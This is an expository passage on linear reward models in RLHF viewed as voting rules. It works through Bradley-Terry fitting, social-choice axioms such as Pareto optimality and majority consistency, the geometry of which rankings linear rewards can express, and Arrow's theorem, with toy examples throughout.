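# Social-choice properties of linear reward models

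## Reward models as voting rules: the setting and the axioms

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to each response a language model might write to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers learn this function from human judgments and then train the language model to write responses that score well. People disagree about which responses are better, but each response gets only one score, so a reward model has to combine conflicting judgments, which makes it a kind of voting rule. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its standard way to assess voting rules is to write down properties that a good rule should have (axioms) and prove which rules have them.

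Much of this work concerns linear reward models, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that, under this restriction, the usual way of fitting a reward model can rank one response above another even when every voter prefers the second.

### From comparisons to a score

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. After collecting many such choices, the developer looks for a reward function that fits them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, set out the usual assumption, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response y has a hidden reward r(y), and an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability

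σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives y about an 88% chance. The developer picks the reward function under which the observed choices are most probable. After taking logarithms and reversing the sign, this amounts to minimising a sum with one term for each comparison:

ln(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

Each term is a penalty that equals ln 2, about 0.69, when the two responses score the same. It falls towards zero as the chosen response scores further above the rejected one, and it grows almost in proportion to the gap when the rejected response scores higher. Training then shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses. Halpern and colleagues point out that strong training can turn a small gap in reward into a large change in what the model writes, so it can also amplify small errors from the fitting stage.

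The statistical idea behind this dates back more than two centuries to the Marquis de Condorcet, who suggested that each vote is a noisy reading of one correct ranking and that a voting rule should find the ranking most likely to be correct. On this view, annotators disagree because of noise, and pooling their votes cancels it.

Noise and disagreement can produce the same data. Suppose 100 annotators compare responses y and y′, and 60 choose y. The comparison may be hard, so that each annotator would pick y six times in ten, or 60 people may firmly prefer y and 40 firmly prefer y′. The fitted reward gap is ln(60/40), about 0.41, in both cases. It estimates a tendency the annotators share in the first case, but in the second it describes nobody's opinion, and the developer has in effect settled the disagreement by majority vote.

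Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) made this point about pooled data in general in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. The noise model describes a single decision maker with an imprecise sense of their own preferences. Researchers pool many people's comparisons to gain accuracy, but this undercuts the reason for using the model. Ge and colleagues add that in AI alignment, people often disagree because their values differ, and there may then be no correct ranking to recover. Axioms are useful here because they do not assume that one exists.

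The analogy between elections and reward modelling is imperfect, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists the main differences. Elections have a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. Annotators see a small sample of an unlimited set of possible texts, and each text reaches only a few annotators. An election also ends with a winner, whereas a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig therefore split the problem into generalising (extending known preferences to new text) and aggregating (combining the preferences of people who disagree), and they say that RLHF research has dealt almost exclusively with generalising. The linear model is attractive partly because it includes both problems.

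### Where the idea came from

The approach started with *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), in which Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues tried to make an autonomous vehicle with failed brakes choose the outcome society would find least bad. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each, collected by Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups of characters the car should spare. They described each alternative by 23 numbers, such as the count of each type of character and whether the people were crossing legally. For each voter, they fitted a vector of weights on those numbers, so that the voter's utility was linear in the features. They then averaged these vectors into one, and the car would pick the alternative with the highest average score. They also proved that most of the common voting rules would select the same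 alternative, but the theorem treats the averaged model as the electorate, so it gives no guarantee about the original voters.

In their 2020 paper, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia dropped the features, gave each alternative its own free utility, and asked which axioms the fitted ranking satisfies. They found that the ranking respects broad agreement but can override a majority. Ge and colleagues then brought the features back, studied them together with the axioms, and coined the term "linear social choice". Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist now at Harvard, co-wrote all three papers.

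### The linear model

In the model of Ge and colleagues there are m candidates. A candidate is a prompt together with a response, because the reward model must be able to score any such pair, even though annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt. (The model thus assumes that candidates with different prompts are comparable at all, an assumption that Dai and Fleisig make openly.) Each candidate c has a known feature vector x_c, a list of d numbers, and no two candidates have the same vector. A parameter vector θ, also d numbers long, gives each candidate the reward

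r_θ(c) = ⟨θ, x_c⟩ = θ₁x_c,₁ + … + θ_d x_c,d.

Sorting the candidates by reward gives a ranking. A strict ranking is feasible if some θ produces it. When there are many more candidates than features, most rankings are not feasible. Ordinary voting theory has no corresponding limit.

Each of n voters submits a ranking of all the candidates, and the list of these rankings is the profile. Ge and colleagues assume that each voter's ranking is feasible, as if voter i had a private vector θ_i. A linear rank aggregation rule takes only the profile, not the vectors, and returns a feasible ranking.

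A loss-based rule chooses θ to minimise

L(θ) = Σ n(a ≻ b) · ℓ(r_θ(b) − r_θ(a)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of distinct candidates, n(a ≻ b) is the number of voters who rank a above b, and ℓ is a loss function. With the logistic loss ℓ(x) = ln(1 + e^x), this is the Bradley-Terry fit. Sometimes no θ attains the minimum. If every voter submits the same ranking, for instance, doubling a θ that produces it always lowers the logistic loss further. In such cases the rule returns a ranking whose parameter vectors come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss.

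A common design for reward models replaces the final layer of a pretrained language model with a new linear layer. The rest of the network turns a prompt and response into a vector of numbers, called an embedding. If the developer freezes that network and trains only the new layer, the embedding is x_c, the new layer's weights are θ, and the linear model is exact. It is no longer exact if the developer also trains the embedding, as many do. Halpern and colleagues regard the linear model as a convenient special case of a more general situation, in which one set of parameters has to score everything.

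The assumption of complete rankings is also unrealistic, since real annotators make only a few comparisons each. Ge and colleagues argue that this strengthens their negative results, because the rules fail even with full information. Their positive results don't require complete rankings, only knowledge of which pairs the voters rank unanimously and which option the majority prefers in each remaining pair. A developer could estimate both from samples.

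### A small profile

A toy case with three candidates, two features and five voters can illustrate each axiom. Let the candidates be a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0, 0).

- Three voters have θ = (2, 1). Their rewards for a, b and c are 2, 1 and 0, so they rank a ≻ b ≻ c.
- Two voters have θ = (−1, 1). Their rewards are −1, 1 and 0, so they rank b ≻ c ≻ a.

Three of the five voters prefer a to b, three prefer a to c, and all five prefer b to c. All six rankings are feasible with these feature vectors, so any failure below comes from the rule, not the geometry.

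Since r(a) = θ₁, r(b) = θ₂ and r(c) = 0, the logistic loss written out in full is

3 ln(1 + e^(θ₂−θ₁)) + 2 ln(1 + e^(θ₁−θ₂)) + 3 ln(1 + e^(−θ₁)) + 2 ln(1 + e^(θ₁)) + 5 ln(1 + e^(−θ₂)).

The minimum lies near θ = (1.24, 1.55). The Bradley-Terry fit therefore returns b ≻ a ≻ c, a ranking that none of the five voters submitted.

### The axioms

A voting rule satisfies *Pareto optimality* (PO) if its output ranks a above b whenever every voter does. In the toy profile, the only unanimous preference is b over c, so three of the six possible rankings are consistent with PO: a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ a ≻ c and b ≻ c ≻ a. The Bradley-Terry fit produces one of these three. Making it violate PO requires more candidates and less convenient features.

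A profile's *pairwise majority consistent* (PMC) ranking places one candidate above another exactly when more than half of the voters do. A profile has at most one such ranking. A rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency if it returns the PMC ranking whenever that ranking exists and is feasible. For the five voters, the PMC ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c, but the Bradley-Terry fit does not produce this ranking.

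The definition needs both conditions. A PMC ranking can exist without any θ that produces it, and then no linear rule could return it. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) leaves out the feasibility condition because it adds a correction to the linear reward that makes every ranking available. A PMC ranking can also fail to exist because of Condorcet cycles. For example, with the same three candidates, three voters with θ equal to (2, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −2) have the rankings a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent and comes from a linear reward. No assignment of scores can match these majorities, since r(a) would have to exceed itself. PMC places no requirement on a rule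 in such a case.

*Condorcet consistency* is a weaker axiom than PMC. It requires that if one candidate (the Condorcet winner) beats every other in a head-to-head majority contest, the voting rule ranks that candidate first.

*Majority consistency* is weaker still. It requires the output to rank a candidate first whenever more than half of the voters do. Three of the five voters rank candidate a first, but the Bradley-Terry fit does not, so it fails this axiom too. The definition needs no feasibility clause because at least one voter submitted a ranking with the majority's favourite on top, and every submitted ranking is assumed to be feasible.

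*Winner monotonicity* requires that if a candidate is first in the output and some voter moves that candidate up in their own ranking, the candidate stays first. Suppose a rule returns a ≻ b ≻ c for the five voters, and then one of the two dissenters switches from b ≻ c ≻ a to b ≻ a ≻ c. Candidate a has gained support, so it must stay first.

*Separability* requires that if a rule returns the same ranking for two profiles, it also returns that ranking for the two profiles combined. Suppose a second group has three voters, two with a ≻ b ≻ c and one with b ≻ a ≻ c. If a rule returns a ≻ b ≻ c for both the group of five and this group, it must return a ≻ b ≻ c for all eight voters. The axiom doesn't apply when the rule ranks the two groups differently.

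Papers define this last axiom differently. Ge and colleagues apply it to whole rankings, as above. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) apply it to each pair, so if a is above b in both groups' outputs, a must be above b in the combined output, regardless of the other candidates. If a rule returns b ≻ a ≻ c for the group of five and a ≻ b ≻ c for the group of three, the whole-ranking axiom doesn't apply because the rankings differ, but the pairwise axiom still requires both a and b to be above c in the combined output. The pairwise axiom is therefore stronger, and a proof that a rule fails it does not show that the rule fails the whole-ranking axiom.

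### Three classical rules

Voting theorists have studied three rules that come up repeatedly in work on reward models.

With m candidates, the Borda rule gives a candidate m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place and so on down to zero, and ranks candidates by their totals. This is equivalent to ranking candidates by how often a random voter prefers them to an opponent chosen uniformly at random. The Copeland rule ranks candidates by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority contests. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the voters' rankings.

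On the five-voter profile they come out as follows.

| Method | Scores | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | a: 6, b: 7, c: 2 | b ≻ a ≻ c |
| Copeland | a: 2, b: 1, c: 0 | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| Kemeny | 4 disagreements for a ≻ b ≻ c, 5 for the runner-up b ≻ a ≻ c | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| Bradley-Terry fit | a: 1.24, b: 1.55, c: 0 | b ≻ a ≻ c |

Borda's choice of b is easy to defend because no voter ranks b last, while two of the five rank a last. Copeland and Kemeny follow the majority. A rule that fails PMC may still be sensible, since reasonable people can want a compromise candidate to win, but failing PO is much harder to defend.

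The rules also differ in the information they use. Copeland is a C1 rule, meaning that it uses only the winner of each majority contest. A C1 rule gives the same result for these five voters as for five who all rank a ≻ b ≻ c, because the majority winners are the same. Borda and Kemeny also use the size of each majority.

In an ordinary election, all three rules satisfy PO, as does every standard voting method. None of the three carries over directly to linear rewards, because the ranking a rule selects may not be feasible.

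### Who the voters are

The most obvious voters are human annotators, and Ge and colleagues have them in mind. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, propose treating written principles as the voters instead. Their inspiration is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using a written list of principles to guide the comparison of responses. One principle might favour the more helpful response, another the more honest, and another the less harmful. Each principle's preference between two responses counts as a vote, and developers can give some principles more weight than others.

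This reading gives the linearity assumption some independent support. According to the linear representation hypothesis, some high-level concepts correspond to directions in a language model's embedding space. If helpfulness is roughly a direction v, then response A is more helpful than response B when ⟨v, x_A − x_B⟩ is positive, which makes helpfulness a linear voter. We have less reason to expect a person's overall taste in text to be linear, though it may come close with rich enough features. Hollender and Kraiczy call the assumption a simplification.

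The two readings matter most for PO because of an objection to it. Large groups are almost never unanimous, so an axiom that applies only to unanimous pairs might hardly ever apply. If voters judged a pair of responses by tossing fair coins, 3 voters would agree a quarter of the time and 20 voters about once in 500,000. Real judgments are correlated, so the true figures must be higher, but unanimity still becomes rarer as the group grows.

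Hollender and Kraiczy accept that agreement becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, but they argue that PO is "more realistic and salient" with a small number of principles. If response A is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than response B, it would be strange to give B the higher reward. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure how often a few principles agree, and they note that principles can legitimately conflict, as when the more helpful response is also the more harmful one.

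Halpern and colleagues defend the axiom without relying on frequency. They argue that unanimity is the strongest signal of consensus voters can give, and that a rule that ignores it fails a standard every common voting rule meets. This seems the better defence, because a method that can get the easiest case wrong may also get harder ones wrong, although that has to be checked case by case.

Treating the voters as principles gives less support to the majority axioms. Siding with the majority has a clear democratic appeal when the voters are people. But with three equally weighted principles, PMC would let helpfulness and honesty together outvote harmlessness on every pair where both conflict with it, and probably no one who writes a constitution for a language model wants that.

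## Which rankings a linear reward can express

The candidates' feature vectors alone determine which rankings are feasible, so the question is geometric. Mathematicians answered much of it long before anyone trained a reward model.

### One cell for each ranking

A linear reward ranks a above b when ⟨θ, x_a⟩ > ⟨θ, x_b⟩, or equivalently when

⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ > 0.

The parameter vectors that score a and b equally form a hyperplane through the origin, perpendicular to x_a − x_b. (A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in the plane or a plane in three dimensions.) This hyperplane separates the values of θ that rank a above b from those that rank b above a. Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of candidates contributes a hyperplane, and together they cut parameter space into cone-shaped cells. Moving θ within a cell changes the rewards but not their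 order, so each cell corresponds to exactly one feasible ranking.

In the toy profile, the candidates a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0, 0) give the lines θ₁ = θ₂, θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 0. These three lines through the origin divide the plane into six cells, so all six rankings were feasible.

With two features, θ is an arrow in the plane, and only its direction affects the ranking. As θ rotates through half a turn, it crosses each of the m(m − 1)/2 lines once, and at each crossing two neighbours in the ranking change places. The half turn takes θ to −θ and reverses the ranking. A full turn passes through m(m − 1) cells if no two of the lines coincide. Four candidates therefore have 12 feasible rankings out of 24, and ten candidates have 90 out of 3,628,800, or one in 40,320.

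With a single feature, a linear reward can express only two rankings, however many candidates there are. Nasipuri and colleagues give the example of three candidates with feature values 0, 1 and 2. If the feature is response length, the reward can favour long responses or short ones, but it cannot rank the medium response first.

### Counting the cells

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the cells for any number of features. His illustration was an art judge who gives each painting d numerical attributes and ranks the paintings by a weighted average. Let Q(m, d) be the number of feasible rankings of m candidates with d features. For candidates in general position (roughly, with no coincidences such as three points on one line),

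Q(m + 1, d) = Q(m, d) + m · Q(m, d − 1),

and Q = 2 whenever m = 2 or d = 1.

Adding a new candidate w to m existing ones creates m new hyperplanes, one for each existing candidate. Each new hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, and the old hyperplanes cut it into Q(m, d − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one old cell in two. The new hyperplanes never cross inside an old cell, because if w ties with both a and b, then a also ties with b, so the crossing lies on an old hyperplane. The m new hyperplanes therefore add m · Q(m, d − 1) cells.

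The recursion gives these counts:

| Candidates | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 120 |
| 7 | 2 | 42 | 352 | 1,512 | 5,040 |
| 10 | 2 | 90 | 1,742 | 18,990 | 3,628,800 |

For a fixed number of features d, the number of rankings of m alternatives that a linear reward can express grows roughly as m to the power 2(d − 1), while the total number of rankings, m!, grows faster than any power of m.

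Cover also expressed the feasible share of the m! rankings as a coin-tossing probability. It equals the chance of getting at most d − 1 tails from m − 2 coins whose probabilities of heads are 1/3, 1/4, and so on down to 1/m. Most of these coins nearly always land tails, so in general the number of features has to be close to the number of candidates before half of all rankings are feasible. With 1,000 candidates, the expected number of heads is about 6 out of 998, and a linear reward needs about 990 features to reach that half.

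Cover's definition of general position excludes three points on a line, four in a plane and so on, but it should also exclude parallel lines between different pairs of candidates, because those pairs share a hyperplane. The corners of a square meet his definition, but their six pairs have only four directions, so the square has 8 feasible rankings, not 12. Adding the square's centre as a fifth candidate creates no new direction, so the count stays at 8. This is the minimum for five points in a plane that are not all on one line, by a theorem of Ungar that m such points determine at least m − 1 slopes, and hence at least 2(m − 1) rankings. *Permutations of point sets in ℝ^d* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) uses this theorem. Embeddings of real text are unlikely to have so many parallel lines, so Cover's count is the better guide.

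### When every ranking is feasible

The table also shows that every ranking is feasible when there are at most d + 1 candidates and their feature vectors are affinely independent.

Points x₁, …, x_k are affinely independent if the only coefficients satisfying both

ζ₁x₁ + … + ζ_k x_k = 0 and ζ₁ + … + ζ_k = 0

are all zero. (Nasipuri and colleagues state the condition the wrong way round in their text: they require such coefficients to exist with not all of them zero, which defines affine dependence.) Three points are affinely independent when they do not lie on a line, and four when they do not lie in a plane. An equivalent condition is that the k − 1 differences x₂ − x₁, …, x_k − x₁ are linearly independent.

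The second form gives a short proof. Any desired reward gaps between candidate 1 and the others give k − 1 linear equations in θ, one for each gap. These equations are independent and have at least k − 1 unknowns, so they always have a solution. A developer can therefore give the candidates any rewards, up to a constant added to every score.

For a single prompt, then, the geometry rarely rules out a ranking, because an embedding has hundreds or thousands of features and annotators might rank four responses. But the same θ has to work for every prompt, and each prompt with four responses adds three equations, one for each difference. Nasipuri and colleagues use embeddings with 768 features in one experiment, so a linear reward on those embeddings can match any combination of rankings on up to 256 prompts if the differences are all independent. With more prompts, some combinations are infeasible,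 and developers usually train on far more than 256.

### A majority ranking that no linear reward produces

Cover noticed that the positions of the candidates affect which rankings are feasible, but not how many. He compared four points at the corners of a quadrangle with three points forming a triangle around a fourth. Both arrangements allow 12 rankings. Each corner of the quadrangle can come first under some θ, but the point inside the triangle can never come first or last.

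A linear reward can rank a candidate strictly first only if the candidate's feature vector lies outside the convex hull of the other candidates' vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If the vector is a weighted average of the others, then because the reward is linear, the candidate's reward is the same weighted average of their rewards, so at least one other candidate has a reward at least as high.

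This can block the majority. Take the toy candidates a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0, 0), and add f = (−1, −1), so that c lies at the centre of the triangle formed by a, b and f. Let there be three voters:

- θ = (3, −1) gives a ≻ c ≻ b ≻ f.
- θ = (−1, 3) gives b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ f.
- θ = (−1, −2) gives f ≻ c ≻ a ≻ b.

Candidate c beats each of the others by two votes to one, a beats b and f, and b beats f. These majorities contain no cycle and give the ranking c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ f. But r(c) is always the average of r(a), r(b) and r(f), so no θ puts c first. This can happen only with four or more candidates. Three candidates either form a triangle, which makes all six rankings feasible, or lie on a line, in which case the voters have only two rankings to choose from and a strict majority submits one of them.

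Ge and colleagues give an example with seven candidates and three features. Six candidates sit one unit from the origin along the axes: p₁ = (1, 0, 0), p₂ = (0, 1, 0), p₃ = (0, 0, 1), and their negatives q₁, q₂ and q₃. The seventh is z = (1/4, 1/4, 1/4). With one choice of numbers, the three voters are as follows.

| Voter's θ | Ranking |
|---|---|
| (1, 0.2, 0.1) | p₁ ≻ z ≻ p₂ ≻ p₃ ≻ q₃ ≻ q₂ ≻ q₁ |
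| (0.2, 1, 0.1) | p₂ ≻ z ≻ p₁ ≻ p₃ ≻ q₃ ≻ q₁ ≻ q₂ |
| (0.2, 0.1, 1) | p₃ ≻ z ≻ p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ q₂ ≻ q₁ ≻ q₃ |

Each voter has a different favourite, and all three rank z second. Candidate z therefore wins every head-to-head contest, and the majority ranking is z ≻ p₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ p₃ ≻ q₃ ≻ q₂ ≻ q₁. This ranking is infeasible because no linear reward puts z strictly first. Let M be the largest of |θ₁|, |θ₂| and |θ₃|. One of the six axis candidates always has reward M, while z has reward (θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4, which is at most 3M/4.

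Candidates that every voter places in the bottom three can stop a linear reward from ranking the majority's choice first. Here those candidates are q₁, q₂ and q₃. Without them, θ = (−1, −1.1, −1.2) would rank z first, with a reward of −0.825, followed by p₁, p₂ and p₃ in the majority's order, with rewards of −1, −1.1 and −1.2. But this θ gives the q candidates the highest rewards, so it fails once they are included.

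PMC does not constrain a rule on these profiles, because its feasibility condition is not met. Condorcet consistency has no such condition, so no linear rule can satisfy it as it stands. Ge and colleagues extend the construction to nine candidates to prove that linear rules that use only majority results cannot satisfy PO.

How much this matters in practice depends on the features. A linear reward always favours an extreme, so it handles "more helpful is better" well and "a medium length is best" badly. Richer features can help. Suppose a voter has an ideal point in feature space and ranks candidates by how close they are to it. Cover showed that such a voter becomes linear after the addition of one feature, the squared length of x, because

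−|x − p|² = 2⟨p, x⟩ − |x|² − |p|²,

and the last term is the same for every candidate. Carbonero and colleagues study these distance-based rankings and give a formula under which four points in the plane allow up to 18 of them, compared with 12 linear rankings. With the extra feature, the candidates a, b, c and f above become affinely independent, and all 24 rankings are feasible. Adding enough further candidates brings the restriction back.

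### Testing feasibility

Counting cells does not tell a developer whether one particular ranking is feasible. Ge and colleagues give a test for this. For every comparison a ≻ b that the reward should respect, require

r_θ(a) ≥ r_θ(b) + 1.

These inequalities are linear in θ, so linear programming can efficiently find a solution or establish that none exists. The 1 is arbitrary because multiplying θ by a large enough number widens any positive gap to 1 or more. A full ranking needs only m − 1 inequalities, one for each pair of neighbours. The test also works for an incomplete list of comparisons, such as the pairs on which all voters agree.

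For the majority ranking c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ f, the inequalities are

0 ≥ θ₁ + 1, θ₁ ≥ θ₂ + 1, and θ₂ ≥ −θ₁ − θ₂ + 1.

The first two constraints give θ₁ ≤ −1 and θ₂ ≤ −2, so θ₁ + 2θ₂ ≤ −5. The last constraint requires θ₁ + 2θ₂ ≥ 1, so the program has no solution.

When the test fails, a short certificate can show why. By Gordan's theorem, a standard result on linear inequalities, exactly one of two things is true of any list of required comparisons. Either some θ satisfies ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩ > 0 for every required a ≻ b, or there are weights μ_ab ≥ 0, not all zero, with

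Σ μ_ab (x_a − x_b) = 0.

They cannot both hold. If they did, the inner product of the sum with θ would be both zero and positive. The harder part of the theorem is that one of them always holds.

Nasipuri and colleagues interpret the weights as a flow, in which each required comparison a ≻ b is an arrow from a to b carrying an amount μ_ab. If ν_a is the flow leaving a minus the flow entering it, the equation becomes Σ ν_a x_a = 0. They call a non-zero flow that satisfies this equation feature-balanced. A list of comparisons is feasible exactly when it has no feature-balanced flow.

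In the simplest case, the short, medium and long responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2, and no reward linear in length can rank them medium ≻ long ≻ short. With one unit of flow from medium to long and one from medium to short, the weighted length differences are 1 − 2 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, which sum to zero. Equivalently, the net flows are 2 at medium and −1 at each of the other two, and 2 · 1 − 1 · 2 − 1 · 0 = 0. Twice the medium response's reward therefore always equals the sum of the other two rewards, so the medium response cannot beat both.

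In the seven-candidate example, sending 3, 2, 2 and 1 units from z to p₁, p₂, p₃ and q₁ is a feature-balanced flow, because 8z = 3p₁ + 2p₂ + 2p₃ + q₁. The flow leaves out q₂ and q₃, so the example works with only the other five candidates. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that if the required comparisons, such as majority results, contain no cycle and the candidates are in general position, a feature-balanced flow with d features has non-zero net flow at d + 2 or more candidates. Five is therefore the fewest possible for three features. The result also gives another proof that a linear reward can express every ranking of d + 1 candidates in general position.

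### Limits on voters and limits on rules

Ge and colleagues assume feasible rankings from the voters and require one from the rule. These two restrictions have opposite effects on the axioms.

PO is achievable if every voter's ranking is feasible. If all voters rank a above b, then so does voter 1, so voter 1's ranking respects every unanimous preference. A rule that always copied voter 1 would satisfy PO, though it would be a dictatorship. When a linear rule violates PO, the violation comes from the rule's choice of ranking, since a feasible ranking that satisfies PO always exists.

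The argument fails without the assumption. Suppose every annotator prefers the medium response to both the short and the long one, and length is the only feature. PO then requires the medium response to come first, but no linear reward can put it there. Nasipuri and colleagues object that developers cannot check the assumption without collecting complete rankings, and that it is strong when candidates greatly outnumber features, since it allows each voter only a tiny share of the m! rankings. They drop the assumption and measure how much the linear reward must then be corrected to satisfy the axioms. Their objection is fair, but the assumption is still useful for negative results, because if a rule fails even when every voter is linear, the failure cannot be blamed on rankings that no linear reward can express.

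Majority rankings have no similar guarantee. A majority ranking combines the results of many contests, each of which may be won by a different set of voters, so it need not match any individual's ranking. For example, none of the three voters in the four-candidate profile ranks c first.

Classical voting rules can return rankings that a linear reward cannot express. On that profile, the Copeland scores of c, a, b and f are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and their Borda scores are 6, 5, 4 and 3, so both rules return c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ f. Kemeny also returns this ranking, because that ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. The ranking is infeasible, so anyone who wants to use these rules with a linear reward has to modify them, and a modified rule may not satisfy the axioms that the original did.

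### Arrow's theorem with linear preferences

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the best-known result in social choice theory, concerns rules that satisfy PO and *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). IIA requires the output's order of two candidates to depend only on how each voter orders those two. Arrow proved that with at least three candidates and no limit on how voters may rank them, every rule that satisfies both conditions is a dictatorship, in which one voter's preferences always prevail. Linear voters cannot submit every ranking, so this conclusion might not hold for them.

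Arrow's impossibility theorem generally still holds when voters rank candidates by linear rewards. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, survey how the theorem is affected when preferences have extra structure. A central result, due to Kalai, Muller and Satterthwaite, is that the impossibility holds if every voter has the same set of possible rankings and voters can order any three alternatives in every possible way. Linear voters meet this condition whenever there are at least two features and no three candidates lie on a line, because any three candidates are then affinely independent.

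The proof considers three candidates at a time. Voters can rank a, b and c in any order, even though most complete rankings are infeasible. By IIA, the output's order of these three depends only on how the voters order them, so Arrow's original theorem implies that one voter is a dictator for the three. The same holds for b, c and f. Both groups contain b and c, and two different voters cannot both dictate the order of that pair, so the same voter is the dictator for both groups. Linking groups in this way shows that this voter dictates the order of all the candidates.

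The exception is a reward model with a single feature. Voters then have only two possible rankings, and an odd number of voters can choose between them by majority vote, which satisfies PO and IIA without a dictator. This is a special case of the main way around Arrow's theorem that Le Breton and Weymark describe, in which alternatives lie along one dimension and each voter's preference declines on both sides of a peak.

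Economists have also studied voters who rank lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes by expected utility. These are linear voters whose features are probabilities, because a lottery's expected utility is the inner product of its outcome probabilities and the voter's utilities. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, report that Kalai and Schmeidler proved Arrow's impossibility for such voters when there are at least four outcomes. Brandl and Brandt avoid the impossibility by allowing both individual and collective preferences over lotteries to be cyclic. A reward model cannot do this, because sorting by score never produces a cycle.

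Arrow's theorem assumes IIA, which neither PO nor PMC requires, so it does not settle whether a linear rule can satisfy both axioms. There is also little reason to want IIA from a reward model, which is meant to use judgments about some responses to score others. Under IIA, the order of two responses could depend only on comparisons between those two.

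## Bradley-Terry fitting when any reward is allowed

Suppose each candidate can have any reward, with no features tying one reward to another. If every pair of candidates is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the candidates by Borda score. This result provides a baseline for judging the effect of the linear restriction.

### Why the fit follows Borda

Let p(a ≻ b) be the share of voters who rank a above b. When all n voters compare every pair, the logistic loss divided by n is

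Σ p(a ≻ b) · ln(1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. At a minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. Two terms involve both a and a given opponent b, one for each direction of the comparison, and together they contribute σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a ≻ b) to the derivative with respect to r(a). Adding these up over all opponents and setting the total to zero gives

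Σ_{b≠a} p(a ≻ b) = Σ_{b≠a} σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The left side is a's Borda score per voter, which is the average number of opponents that a beats in a voter's ranking. The right side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for a. The fit therefore matches every candidate's total number of wins, though it may get individual contests wrong.

Now add σ(0) = 1/2 to both sides, as if a also played against itself. The right side becomes f(r(a)), where

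f(t) = Σ_c σ(t − r(c))

and the sum covers all the candidates, a included. This function f is the same for every candidate, and it is strictly increasing. A candidate therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof assumes that some finite rewards minimize the loss. Noothigattu and colleagues show that such rewards exist exactly when, for any two candidates linked by comparisons, a chain of wins leads from each to the other. With complete rankings, this condition fails only if the candidates split into an upper and a lower group, with every voter ranking all of the upper group above all of the lower group. Widening the gap between the groups then always reduces the loss, and in the limit each group has a separate fit. The ranking still follows Borda, because every upper candidate gets the same number of points from beating the lower group, and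 that number exceeds any lower candidate's total.

Annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so an unrestricted fit treats each prompt as a separate election, and adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt does not change how well they fit the comparisons.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for total wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford. This early work assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the preferences, in which case Borda and majority rule agree, because a beats b more than half the time exactly when r(a) > r(b). *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the equivalence between Borda and Bradley-Terry rankings in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF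 in 2023.

Developers usually train a language model on the reward with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. If training reaches the exact optimum, it multiplies the starting probability of each response y by a factor proportional to e^(βr(y)), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Because of the equivalence, the responses with the highest Borda scores then gain the most in relative terms, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

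### Unanimous preferences survive, but majority rankings may not

The fit satisfies PO. Suppose every voter ranks a above b. Any voter who ranks b above some third candidate z also ranks a above z, so a does at least as well as b against every z. Because a also beats b in every ranking, its Borda score is at least one point per voter higher than b's, and the fit gives it a higher reward.

PMC fails on the five-voter profile, in which three voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c and two rank b ≻ c ≻ a. The Borda scores, divided by the number of voters and opponents, are 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for c, so the fit puts b above the majority's choice, a. The fitted probabilities show where the error comes from:

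| Contest | Share of voters | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

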